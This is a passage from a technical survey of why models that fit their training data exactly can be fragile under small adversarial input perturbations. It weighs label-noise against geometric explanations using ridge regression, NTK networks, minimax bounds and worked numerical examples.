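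The same corrections have almost no effect on a fresh test input. The inner product of the input's weak part with any one $w_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2 = T^2/R_{k^*}$. The $n$ corrections together therefore add $n\cdot(\sigma^2/T^2)\cdot(T^2/R_{k^*}) = n\sigma^2/R_{k^*}$ to the standard risk, which tends to zero. An adversary restores the corrections' effect by pushing the test input along their sum, a direction in which the input had almost no component. Hao and Zhang explain that near-perpendicular weak features keep standard risk low and that the worst-case perturbation destroys this perpendicularity.

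### One strong direction and 10,000 weak ones

Suppose there are 100 examples, one direction of variance 1, 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, and noise of variance 1. The true vector has length 1 and lies along the direction of variance 1. These figures come from the formulas above, not from a paper.

The weak directions have total variance $T = 10$. Since $r_0 = 11$ and $r_1 = 10{,}000$, the critical index is 1 for any $b$ between 0.11 and 100. The noise adds about $1/100 + 100/10{,}000 = 0.02$ to the standard risk, and shrinking the signal adds 0.008. The noise also adds about $100/10 = 10$ to the squared length of the fitted vector. A perturbation of radius 1 therefore adds about 10 to the squared error, several hundred times the standard risk. The same perturbation can change the true function's value by at most 1.

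Radius 1 is about 30 per cent of the length of a typical input, which is $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$. But the attack is along a weak direction, where inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.03. It therefore moves the input by about 30 standard deviations, to a point that would practically never occur under the data distribution.

The contrast is larger with more data. If $T$ stays at 10 and the number of weak directions is $n^2$, then with 10,000 examples the noise adds only 0.0002 to the standard risk but 1,000 to the squared length.

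With noiseless labels, the interpolator is the projection of the true vector and in this example has a squared length of about 0.91. Hao and Zhang compare this with the noisy case and conclude that a noiseless fit is "always robust to adversarial attacks" and that fitting noise causes the fragility. Their conclusion holds here even under consistent perturbations, because noise raises the squared length of the interpolator's component perpendicular to the true vector from about 0.08 to about 10.

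### What the trade-off theorem for ridge regression rules out

A ridge penalty $\lambda$ shortens the fitted vector, so it may seem an easy remedy. In the example with 100 examples, the same approximations give:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Standard risk | Expected squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

A penalty of 0.3 triples the standard risk but cuts the squared length to about a ninth. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the attack.

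Hao and Zhang's second theorem seems to deny this. Under an additional condition, for every penalty $\lambda > 0$ and every radius $\alpha$,

$$\frac{R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\|\theta^*\|^2\,R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_0)} + \frac{R_{\text{adv}}(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\alpha^2} \to \infty .$$

The proof divides the penalties into three ranges. If $\lambda \le T/n$, the penalty is too small to keep the length from diverging. If $\lambda \ge \lambda_1$, the penalty shrinks even the strongest part of the signal, and the standard risk stays on the order of the signal's variance. Between these ranges, the penalty removes most of the signal in directions with variance below $\lambda$, but noise in those directions still lengthens the vector. Over much of this middle range, the product of standard risk and squared length is at least a constant times $\sigma^2\|\theta^*\|^2\sqrt q$, where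 $q = \max(k^*/n,\ n/R_{k^*})$.

The additional condition has three parts, all of which concern the signal and the variances. The first uses what Hao and Zhang call the cross effective rank,

$$s_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\theta_i^2\big)\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)}{\|\theta^*\|^2\,\lambda_{k+1}^2},$$

which must reach $n\sqrt q$ at some index below $k^*$. In effect, neither the variances nor the signal may fall off quickly. The second part requires the loss of signal to grow without limit, relative to the ridgeless fit, once the penalty is far above the level of the weak directions. The third keeps the noise from drowning the signal.

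The example above does not satisfy the condition for large $n$, because all its signal lies in one direction. With 10,000 examples, a penalty of 0.03 gives a standard risk of about 0.001, and the noise adds about 1 to the squared length instead of 1,000. Hao and Zhang acknowledge such cases, writing that an estimator that keeps only the leading directions is both accurate and robust if the variances or the signal fall off fast. But they object that in practice nobody knows how many directions to keep.

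Even where the condition holds, the theorem is weaker than their summary of it, which is that no penalty can make both risks small. The first term of the sum contains the ratio of the standard risk to that of the ridgeless fit, not the standard risk itself. This ratio can diverge while both risks in it tend to zero. The lower bound on the product allows this, since $\sqrt q$ also tends to zero.

One of Hao and Zhang's own examples shows that it can happen. The variances there are $\lambda_i = i^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}$, the signal satisfies $\theta_i^2 = 1/(i\log^2(i+1))$, and the noise variance is $n^{-1/4}$. Take a penalty of $n^{-0.3}$. The noise's contribution to the squared length is then at most

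$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top)}{(n\lambda)^2} \approx \frac{n^{-0.25}\cdot n^{1.5}}{n^{1.4}} = n^{-0.15},$$

which vanishes, and the upper bound that Hao and Zhang prove on the standard risk also tends to zero. The ridge estimator is accurate in the limit and no more sensitive than the true function. It only becomes accurate more slowly than the interpolator does. The theorem thus establishes a price for robustness in speed of convergence. It does not show that ridge regression fails to provide robustness, and a remedy that works by fitting less of the noise is what the noise explanation would predict.

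### Two-layer networks in the NTK regime

Hao and Zhang extend the first theorem to two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output the positive part of their input. The networks are so wide that training stays in the NTK regime. The inputs have $p$ coordinates and total variance $l = \sum_j\lambda_j$, and the network has $m$ hidden units. The conditions require $p$ to grow faster than both $n$ and $l$, $m$ to grow faster than $p^2$, and $l$ to grow faster than $n^{3/4}$. The true function must itself be a linearized network whose parameters lie within a fixed distance of the random starting values. Gradient descent then reaches a solution whose standard risk tends to zero, while

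$$R_{\text{adv}} \ge c\,\alpha^2\sigma^2\,\frac{nT}{l^2} \to \infty .$$

In the paper's example of inputs that meet the conditions, $p = n^2$, $m = e^n$ and $l$ is of order $n^{4/5}$, so the bound grows like $n^{1/5}$. The proof sketch approximates the worst change in output within radius $\alpha$ as $\alpha$ times the length of the gradient at the test input. For a nonlinear function, this is accurate only when the perturbation is small.

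Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that the assumptions on the true function "effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model". The proof bears out the substance of the objection, although the linear form comes from the conditions on the inputs. When inputs have many more coordinates than there are examples and their variance is spread widely, any two of them are nearly perpendicular. The kernel's nonlinear formula then involves only small inner products and is close to a straight line. Hao and Zhang accordingly replace the kernel matrix by

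$$\tilde K = a\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + \frac{1}{2p}\Big(XX^\top + \big(1-\tfrac1\pi\big)\,l\,I\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is the matrix of ones and $a$ is a constant.

Apart from the constant term, this is the matrix of ridge regression with $n\lambda \approx 0.68\,l$. This explains the form of the bound, because a ridge penalty of that size also gives a squared length of order $n\sigma^2T/l^2$. The network still fits every label exactly because the nonlinear part of the kernel, which contributes the multiple of the identity, lets it adjust its output at each training input almost separately. In this regime the network's sensitivity comes from a linear component that behaves like a regularized regression, so the theorem is little evidence about networks that learn curved functions.

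### A floor under every exact fit

A result about the minimum-norm interpolator does not settle whether some other exact fit would be robust. Peng and Yang address this question in a different setting. Their inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with a density bounded above and away from zero, the dimension $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, and their lower bound assumes Gaussian noise. The true function has Hölder smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta \le 1$ this means that $|f(x)-f(z)| \le L\|x-z\|^\beta$ for a constant $L$, and larger values of $\beta$ impose similar bounds on derivatives. They again consider all estimators that miss each training label by at most $\delta$.

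The yardstick is minimax risk: the risk on the least favourable true function, for the estimator that does best by this measure. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had determined its order when any estimator is allowed:

$$\alpha^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The first term reflects how much the true function itself can change within the adversary's radius $\alpha$, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from $n$ examples. For estimators that must come within $\delta$ of every label, Peng and Yang prove that a third term appears:

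$$\int_{[0,1]^d} \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\alpha}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx ,$$

where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. For an exact fit this is the largest squared noise value within the adversary's reach, averaged over test inputs.

The proof is short. Let the true function be zero everywhere, so the labels are only noise. An exact fit then has the value $\xi_i$ at $x_i$. If $x_i$ lies within distance $\alpha$ of the test input, the adversary can move the test input to $x_i$ and cause a squared error of $\xi_i^2$. It will choose the training input within that distance that has the largest noise. The argument does not depend on how the function behaves between the training inputs.

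Suppose that 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly over the unit interval and that the adversary's radius is 0.01. About 20 training inputs are within reach of a typical test input, and the largest of 20 squared noise values averages about $4.9\sigma^2$. With 10,000 training inputs, about 200 are within reach, and the average rises to about $9\sigma^2$. More data make an exact fit less robust, because each new label adds another noise value that the adversary may be able to reach. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A method that can smooth over the noise improves with more data or, under a strong attack, at least does not get worse.

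The third term depends on $n\alpha^d$, which is roughly the number of training inputs within reach. When $n\alpha^d$ tends to zero, the term is of order $n\alpha^d$, as is the chance that any training input is within reach. When $n\alpha^d$ stays above a constant, the adversarial risk no longer tends to zero. Once $n\alpha^d$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$, the risk grows like $\log(n\alpha^d)$, and every exact fit does worse in this minimax sense than a model that always predicts zero. The critical radius is therefore $n^{-1/d}$, about the spacing between training inputs.

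Near-exact fits do no better if $\delta$ is a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation. The extra adversarial risk disappears only when $\delta$ exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. This threshold makes sense because the largest of $n$ Gaussian noise values is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and an estimator that may miss by that much need not follow the noise anywhere. If $\delta$ grows more slowly, like $(\log n)^t$ with $t < 1/2$, and the radius is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, the adversarial risk falls more slowly than any power of $n$.

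Peng and Yang also construct exact fits that attain the floor. They take a non-interpolating estimator that is optimal under attack and change its value only at the training inputs, to match the labels. This leaves the standard risk unchanged, because a test input lands on one of these points with probability zero, but raises the adversarial risk by the third term. Narrow continuous spikes work as well as these jumps if their width shrinks fast enough. For $\beta = 1$ in one dimension, a width of $n^{-5/3}$ suffices, which is 0.00001 for 1,000 examples. The two estimators differ only in the spikes, which exist only to reach the noisy labels, so this is the clearest demonstration that fitted noise by itself can destroy robustness.

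The floor applies to neural networks of any architecture if the sum of their squared training errors stays below a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$. Hou and colleagues prove a similar result for the minimum-norm interpolator of deep ReLU networks in the NTK regime. In fixed dimension and for any bounded true function, its adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(n\alpha^d)$ as $n\alpha^d$ tends to infinity. They also study a kernel, adapted from work by Haas and co-authors, that adds a spike of width $n^{-3/d}$ to the NTK. Its minimum-norm interpolator has vanishing standard risk for smooth true functions, but its adversarial risk diverges in the same way. Benign overfitting and fragility can therefore coexist in a nonlinear model, which Hao and Zhang's network theorem left in doubt.

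The argument has little force in high dimension, because the adversary must be able to reach a training input. With 1,000 examples, the critical radius $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.001 in one dimension, 0.03 in two and 0.5 in ten, ignoring constants. With 60,000 examples and 784 coordinates, typical of a data set of small images, it is 0.99, nearly the whole range of a coordinate. Peng and Yang present this as a blessing of dimensionality. But it also prevents their lower bound from explaining why imperceptible changes to an image mislead a network, unless the images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. The assumption that the density is positive throughout the cube excludes that case.

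### Simulations and a test on car data

Peng and Yang compare six methods on one-dimensional data with inputs between −2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5. For the true function $x^3 - x$ and 80 training examples, the median losses over 100 repetitions were:

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within about 0.9 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
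| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods share one underlying estimator and have the same loss without an attack, so the differences between them at radius 0.05 come only from how closely they follow the labels. The singular-kernel method is nearly as accurate as the local polynomial on unaltered inputs and about five times worse under attack. Its loss of 0.827 is close to what the floor predicts, since on average two training inputs lie within reach of a test input and the largest squared noise value within reach averages about 0.7. The network's figures are much less certain, with standard errors of 0.822 and 2.155, and it was already inaccurate without an attack.

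The curse of sample size also appears. For the true function $x + \cos(3x)$ and a radius of 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples raised the singular-kernel method's adversarial loss from 1.233 to 2.246, but lowered the local polynomial's from 0.191 to 0.121.

The test on real data uses Auto MPG, a set of 392 cars, and the task is to predict their fuel economy. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 of the cars and tracked its errors on the other 92, repeating this for 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median standard error rose 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681, between epoch 30 and epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The adversarial error at radius 0.1, with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rose from 1.313 to 3.042. With all seven predictors, the increase was smaller. This fits the theory, since the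 radius of 0.1 is above $n^{-1/d}$ for two inputs (about 0.06) but below it for seven (about 0.44).

However, the car data are not enough to isolate the role of noise. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 the network fits more noise, but it also fits finer detail in the signal and changes its parameters in other ways, and nobody can remove the noise from the labels to see how much fragility remains. The simulations could have included a noiseless run, but every reported run has noise of the same variance.

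### Whether noise is necessary

Together, these results establish that fitting noise exactly is sufficient for fragility in regression under stated conditions, which are partly geometric. In the linear case, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ lengthens the fitted vector by an amount proportional to $n/T$, which depends only on the inputs. With 100 examples and 10,000 weak directions, $n/T$ is 10. In the isotropic example, with 250 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the corresponding factor was about 0.33, so the same noise did roughly a thirtieth of the damage. In Peng and Yang's setting, the noise matters only if the adversary can reach it.

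Fitting noise may also not be enough to cause fragility in classification, or under other training methods. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu) shows that benign overfitting can occur in linear classifiers trained adversarially, on inputs altered to maximize the loss. Hao and Zhang regard this as consistent with their theorem, because it requires a low noise level. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) finds that, under an assumption on the data distribution, networks that interpolate after adversarial training can still predict well under attack. A classifier needs only the right sign, whereas an exact regression fit must reproduce the full size of every label error.

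The claim that fragility requires fitted noise is separate, and the only direct argument for it is Hao and Zhang's observation that a noiseless fit is a projection. But a projection can still be vulnerable to consistent perturbations. Its component perpendicular to the true vector was negligible in the example with 10,000 weak directions, but made up most of the noiseless fit in the isotropic example.

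The argument also assumes that the true function is linear. If it is not, the labels contain a part that no linear model can represent, and an exact fit must fit that part as if it were noise. The formula $\xi^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\xi$ for the added squared length holds for any vector $\xi$, random or not. Suppose the labels in the example with 10,000 weak directions are $z + (z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $z$ is the strong coordinate. These labels contain no noise, but the quadratic part has variance 1 and adds about 10 to the squared length, as the noise did. The standard risk is about 1, so the fit is inaccurate as well as fragile, and this is not a case of benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang account for this effect in their network theorem by including in $\sigma^2$ the error of approximating the true function by a linearized network. But if "noise" includes everything the model class cannot express,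 the claim that noise causes the fragility becomes harder to refute and less informative.

Peng and Yang's theorems also bear on whether noise is necessary for fragility. When the labels are noiseless, their third term is zero, and their construction yields exact fits that are as robust as any estimator can be, up to constants. Exact fitting therefore does not by itself cause fragility in their setting. But their construction starts from an estimator chosen for its robustness. Gradient descent selects an exact fit for its small norm instead, and the theorems do not establish whether that fit is robust.

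## The view that geometry causes it: linear models without noise

Donhauser and colleagues show that a ridge penalty, which keeps the estimator from fitting the labels exactly, improves robustness even when the labels are noiseless. Fitted noise therefore cannot be the only cause of fragility. In their regression setting, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, every label equals $x^\top\theta^*$, and the number of dimensions $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together, with $d/n$ tending to a constant $\gamma$. The adversary may make only consistent perturbations, and they call the adversarial risk under these perturbations the robust risk.

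### The parallel and the orthogonal error

Let $\theta^*$ have length 1. The parallel error $e_\parallel = |1-\theta^{*\top}\hat\theta|$ measures how far the fitted vector misses the truth along the truth's own direction. The orthogonal error $e_\perp$ is the length of the component of $\hat\theta$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. On an isotropic Gaussian test input, the prediction error is a normal random variable with variance $e_\parallel^2 + e_\perp^2$, which is the standard risk. A consistent attack of radius $\alpha$ adds $\alpha e_\perp$ to the size of that error. Squaring and averaging gives

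$$R = e_\parallel^2 + (1+\alpha^2)\,e_\perp^2 + \alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;e_\perp\sqrt{e_\parallel^2+e_\perp^2}.$$

Without an attack the two errors count equally. Under attack the orthogonal error counts for more.

In the example with 250 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the noiseless interpolator has a component of 0.25 along the truth and 0.433 orthogonal to it. Shrinking the vector by 1 per cent lowers the orthogonal error by 0.0043 and raises the parallel error by only 0.0025. These changes cancel almost exactly in the standard risk, which is a sum of squares, because the parallel error starts out larger, at 0.75, and so a change in it has more effect. But the terms in the robust risk that contain $\alpha$ fall. A small ridge penalty has the same first-order effect, so for every positive radius, some positive penalty lowers the robust risk. The orthogonal error initially falls faster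 than the parallel error rises whenever there are more than two dimensions per example.

The main theorem of Donhauser and colleagues gives both errors for every penalty $\lambda$. In an equivalent form, the parallel error tends to

$$g(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda+1-\gamma)^2+4\gamma\lambda}-(\lambda+1-\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

and the standard risk tends to $g(\lambda) - \lambda g'(\lambda) + \gamma\sigma^2 g'(\lambda)$. The last term is the contribution of label noise. Subtracting $g(\lambda)^2$ from the standard risk leaves $e_\perp^2$. Simulations with 1,000 examples closely match these limits.

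### In regression, the gain is shrinkage

Donhauser and colleagues plot their regression results for a radius of 0.4, which in 1,000 dimensions is about 1.3 per cent of the length of a typical input. For the example with four dimensions per example, the formulas give these values (calculated here, not taken from the paper):

| Estimator | Parallel error | Orthogonal error | Standard risk | Robust risk |
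|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.750 | 0.433 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| Best ridge penalty, $\lambda \approx 3.5$ | 0.875 | 0.226 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| Interpolator divided by two | 0.875 | 0.217 | 0.813 | 0.945 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The interpolator, at about 1.02, does slightly worse than a predictor that ignores its input. The best ridge penalty improves on both, but halving the interpolator does even better, at about 0.94.

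This holds for every ridge penalty, not only in this example. Every ridge solution lies in the training span, and of all vectors in that span, the projection of the truth makes the smallest angle with the truth. With noiseless labels, the interpolator is that projection, so adding a penalty cannot reduce the angle between the fitted vector and the truth. In the example, the penalty lowers the cosine of that angle from 0.5 to 0.484. For any ridge solution, the multiple of the interpolator with the same parallel error has an orthogonal error that is no larger. Any gain from a ridge penalty here therefore comes from shortening the vector.

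Shortening the interpolator helps because it has recovered little of the truth, which makes predictions closer to zero safer. At radius 0.4, always predicting zero beats the interpolator when there are more than about 3.6 dimensions per example, and beats every other vector in the training span when there are more than about 10.8.

Even a modest amount of label noise adds more to the gap in robust risk than this effect does. With noise of variance 0.2, a level that Donhauser and colleagues also plot, the same formulas give a robust risk of about 1.15 for the interpolator and 0.98 for the best ridge estimator. The gap is 0.17, compared with 0.06 without noise.

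Donhauser notes in a reply to a reviewer that classification error depends on the direction of the estimator but not on its length, so halving $\hat\theta$ would not change a linear classifier's decisions. The regression result therefore does not directly explain why classifiers are fragile.

### Classification: the robust maximum-margin solution

Donhauser and colleagues treat classification separately. The inputs are again isotropic Gaussian, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate, so the true vector is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to $\alpha$, a common model of attacks on images. A consistent adversary does not change the first coordinate, so its best attack lowers the classifier's score for the correct class by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values of all parameters except the first.

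The robust error then depends heavily on how the classifier spreads its parameters. Suppose a classifier in 1,000 dimensions has a parameter vector of length 1, with a component of 0.9 along the truth. Its standard error is 14 per cent however the rest of the vector is distributed. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its robust error is about 16 per cent if the rest is in a single coordinate, and about 83 per cent if it is spread evenly over the other 999.

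The classifiers come from adversarial training with the logistic loss and a ridge penalty. As the penalty goes to zero, their direction tends to that of the robust maximum-margin solution,

$$\hat\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta \|\theta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(x_i+\delta)^\top\theta \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every allowed } \delta .$$

Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction. This solution classifies every altered training input correctly, so it is the adversarial counterpart of an interpolator. Regression has no useful counterpart, because adversarial training with unrestricted perturbations prevents an exact fit, and training with consistent perturbations, which leave the true response unchanged, reveals the direction of the true parameter vector.

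In simulations with 1,000 examples, 8,000 dimensions and $\alpha = 0.1$, both the standard and the robust error are lowest at a positive penalty. As the penalty falls further, the classifier reaches perfect accuracy on the altered training inputs, and its test errors then get substantially worse. The test errors therefore depend on which exact fit training selects, as well as on whether it fits exactly. Stopping gradient descent early helps in the same way. *Maximizing the robust margin provably overfits on noiseless data*, a workshop poster by Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, adds that the regularized solutions that perform better have a negative robust margin, so they misclassify some altered training inputs. In the comparison at $\alpha = 0.1$ with up to eight dimensions per example, robust errors reach about 0.3, which also limits how much a penalty can reduce them.

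For attacks that shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, a theorem expresses the limiting errors through the solution of an optimization problem in a few scalar variables, which has to be solved numerically. The resulting curves agree with the simulations and show the advantage of the penalty, but the theorem does not establish that advantage as a general inequality.

The results barely change when Donhauser and colleagues repeat the adversarial training with consistent perturbations, which never cross the true boundary. They make this check because unrestricted perturbations could bring noise back in. With $\alpha = 0.1$, such perturbations can push an input across the boundary whenever its first coordinate is smaller than 0.1 in size, which happens for about 8 per cent of inputs.

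Their conjectured explanation is that the maximum-margin solution is not sparse enough. The true classifier has a large average margin, about 0.8, but the closest of 1,000 inputs typically lies only about 0.001 from its boundary. Maximizing the *smallest* margin requires moving the boundary away from such inputs. In high dimension the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the solution has to adjust to each of them separately, using many coordinates. A strong penalty keeps the parameters small, and for small parameters the logistic loss is nearly linear. Training then favours a large average margin and few nonzero parameters. In the simulations, the sum of absolute parameter values, at fixed Euclidean length, closely follows the robust error.

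The same account explains why flipping a moderate share of the training labels, surprisingly, lowers the robust error of the unpenalized classifier. With the flipped labels, no linear classifier can fit all the altered inputs, so training no longer reaches the maximum-margin solution. A well-chosen penalty still does better. Since the flipped labels help by making an exact fit impossible, the result is not evidence that fitting noise is harmless.

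The benefit of a penalty depends on the attack and the training method. A ridge penalty brings almost no benefit when attacks in both training and testing are limited in Euclidean length. Donhauser and colleagues expected this, because such attacks penalize the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which does not affect a linear classifier's decisions. A penalty also does not help classifiers trained on unaltered inputs and tested with coordinatewise attacks. Their robust error reaches its maximum as soon as there are more dimensions than examples, even with the best penalty. Exact fitting cannot explain why these classifiers are fragile without noise, because looser fits are just as fragile.

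Other data can also reverse the conclusion. Chen and colleagues prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit benignly. Their result extends to adversarial risk, which can be near-optimal under moderate perturbations when the inputs come from a mixture distribution. The results probably differ because well-separated clusters leave few inputs near the decision boundary, whereas in Donhauser and colleagues' setting the boundary passes through the densest part of a single Gaussian distribution.

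### Handwritten digits with the difficult images removed

Donhauser and colleagues look for the effect in neural networks using the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first remove images that might carry noise by training networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units on the full training data and discarding every image that at least one of the networks needs more than 100 epochs to fit. They then train networks with a single hidden layer on 2,000 images. To estimate robust accuracy, they attack each test image with ten gradient steps, again limiting the change to each pixel.

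Donhauser and colleagues measure the difference between the best robust accuracy during training and the robust accuracy at the end. For networks with up to 10,000 hidden units, they report a difference of no more than about five percentage points, with or without the difficult images.

This effect is small, and random fluctuation alone produces a gain because the best epoch can never score below the last. Some images that are slow to fit may also be correctly labelled, and some mislabelled ones may be easy to fit. The experiment makes it less likely that label errors explain the whole gap, but it does not establish that the geometry of the linear models explains the rest.

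### Signal spread over aliases

*Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) gives a more extreme noiseless example. The input is a single number between −1 and 1, and the true function is the constant 1, so every label is $+1$ and the true classifier is perfectly robust. The $n$ training inputs are evenly spaced. The model is linear in $B$ features, where $B$ is much larger than $n$: a constant, and sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. The adversary can change the features only by moving the input.

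With ten training inputs 0.2 apart, the wave $\cos(10\pi x)$ equals 1 at every one of them, as do $\cos(20\pi x)$, $\cos(30\pi x)$ and so on. The training data cannot distinguish these waves from the constant function. In signal processing they are called aliases. The constant function is itself an exact fit, but the minimum-norm solution divides the value 1 between the constant and all its aliases, because several small coefficients have a smaller sum of squares than one large coefficient. To counteract this, Narang and colleagues give the constant feature a larger weight, which makes it cheaper to use. If $w$ is its share of the total weight, the constant part of the fitted function is

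$$s = \frac{nw}{nw + 1 - w}.$$

With 100 training inputs, 10,000 features and $w = 0.001$, the constant part is 0.09 and 50 aliases supply the other 0.91 (the figures in this example are again calculated here, not taken from the paper). The aliases add up at the training inputs and nearly cancel elsewhere, so the fitted function is 1 at each training input and about 0.08 over most of the interval. About 0.0003 to either side of each training input, the aliases overshoot and the function dips to −0.12. This resembles the Gibbs phenomenon, the overshoot that appears when a finite sum of waves approximates a jump.

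The function is negative at only about 1.7 per cent of test inputs, so the classifier is right about 98 per cent of the time. But every input lies within 0.01 of a training input and its dips below zero. An adversary that can move each input by up to 0.01 can therefore make the classifier wrong everywhere.

Narang and colleagues set $B = n^p$ and $w = n^{-q}$ and let $n$ grow. They prove that if $q$ lies between 1 and $p$, the classification error tends to zero, but the adversarial error, for a radius of order $1/n$, tends to one, and the regression error does not tend to zero. If $q < 1$, the constant part tends to 1 and all three errors tend to zero. The proof uses a closed formula for the sum of the aliases to locate the points where the fitted function changes sign.

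The dips also appear in variants of this setup. When the training inputs are random, the simulated adversarial error approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, because about $1/e$ of test inputs have no training input within $1/n$. Polynomial features produce similar dips. Narang and colleagues prove the same limits for features that are random combinations of the waves, if there are enough such features. With too few, adversarial examples persist but no longer cluster around the training inputs.

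In one dimension, Peng and Yang's lower bound takes effect at the same scale, a radius of $1/n$. Their adversary moves the test input to a training point with a wrong label, whereas here all the labels are right and the adversary moves the input to a dip in the fitted function beside a training point.

However, the result requires the model to favour the true function less as the number of training inputs grows. If $w$ stays at 0.001 and $B$ at 10,000, the constant part increases with $n$, and beyond about 250 training inputs the dips no longer go below zero.

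### The reply that the effect is mild

For regression, the calculation supports Hao and Zhang's reply that the effect is mild and matches that of the true function. In the example with 250 examples, an attack of radius 0.4 adds 0.27 to the interpolator's standard risk of 0.75. Of this, 0.24 comes from the attack compounding an error that the interpolator already makes, and 0.03 comes from the interpolator's sensitivity alone. For comparison, an unrestricted attack of the same radius changes the true function's value by a squared difference of 0.16. Whatever the inputs, the component of a noiseless interpolator perpendicular to the truth is at most half as long as the truth. By contrast, noise of variance 1 in the example with 10,000 weak directions contributes about 1.6 at this radius.

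The reply is less convincing for classification, where an error rate cannot diverge and the length of the parameter vector is irrelevant. In the model of Narang and colleagues, the fitted function is still a projection, and its norm in the space of weighted features is no larger than that of the true function. But the adversary changes the input, and high-frequency features are sensitive to small changes in the input. The damage is mild when measured by squared error, which is about 1.25 at the bottom of a dip compared with an average of 0.83 without an attack, but total when measured by the sign of the prediction. Hao and Zhang's statement that a noiseless fit is always robust therefore does not extend to classifiers that are nonlinear in their input.

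Both noiseless examples are nevertheless poor regression fits. The interpolator in 1,000 dimensions recovers a quarter of the signal, and the one built from waves recovers about a tenth. Neither is a regression fit that is accurate on ordinary inputs and fragile under attack, the combination that Hao and Zhang derive from noise.

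## The view that geometry causes it: trained networks and low-dimensional data

An estimator can be accurate on ordinary inputs and fit noiseless labels exactly but still be fragile if training leaves some of its random starting values in place. Input changes outside the span of the training data do not affect the minimum-norm interpolator's output. However, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach that interpolator only if it starts inside the span, for example at zero, and neural networks start from random parameters.

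### What gradient descent leaves in place

Since gradient descent on the squared error moves the parameters only within the training span, the perpendicular component of the starting vector $\theta_0$, which is $(I-P)\,\theta_0$, never changes. The iterates therefore converge to

$$\hat\theta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y + (I-P)\,\theta_0 .$$

With 250 examples in 1,000 dimensions, 750 dimensions are perpendicular to the span. If the starting entries are independent with standard deviation $s$, the leftover $(I-P)\theta_0$ has length about $s\sqrt{750} \approx 27s$. A common choice for networks is $s = 1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, which gives a leftover of length 0.87, compared with 1 for the true vector in this example.

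If the inputs vary equally in all 1,000 dimensions, the leftover adds $750s^2$ to the standard risk, so it shows up in ordinary test errors. Suppose instead that the true vector and every training and test input lie in the same 250-dimensional subspace. The fit then recovers the true vector exactly, the leftover is perpendicular to every test input, and the standard risk is zero for any $s$. But an adversary who moves an input out of the subspace by a distance $\alpha$ can change the prediction by $27s\alpha$ without changing the true value. For $s = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this raises the squared error from 0 to about 7.5, even though the training labels contain no noise.

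Real data usually vary a little in every direction rather than lying exactly in a subspace, but part of the starting value can still outlast a long training run. Along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $n\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the training data in that direction, each step multiplies the remaining part of the starting value by $1 - tn\lambda$. The step size $t$ has to be small enough for the direction with the largest variance, $\lambda_1$. If $t = 1/(n\lambda_1)$, a direction with one ten-thousandth of that variance keeps 90 per cent of its starting value after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000.

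### Two-layer networks trained on a subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, carry this argument over to classification with a network of $m$ hidden neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\max(w_i^\top x,\,0).$$

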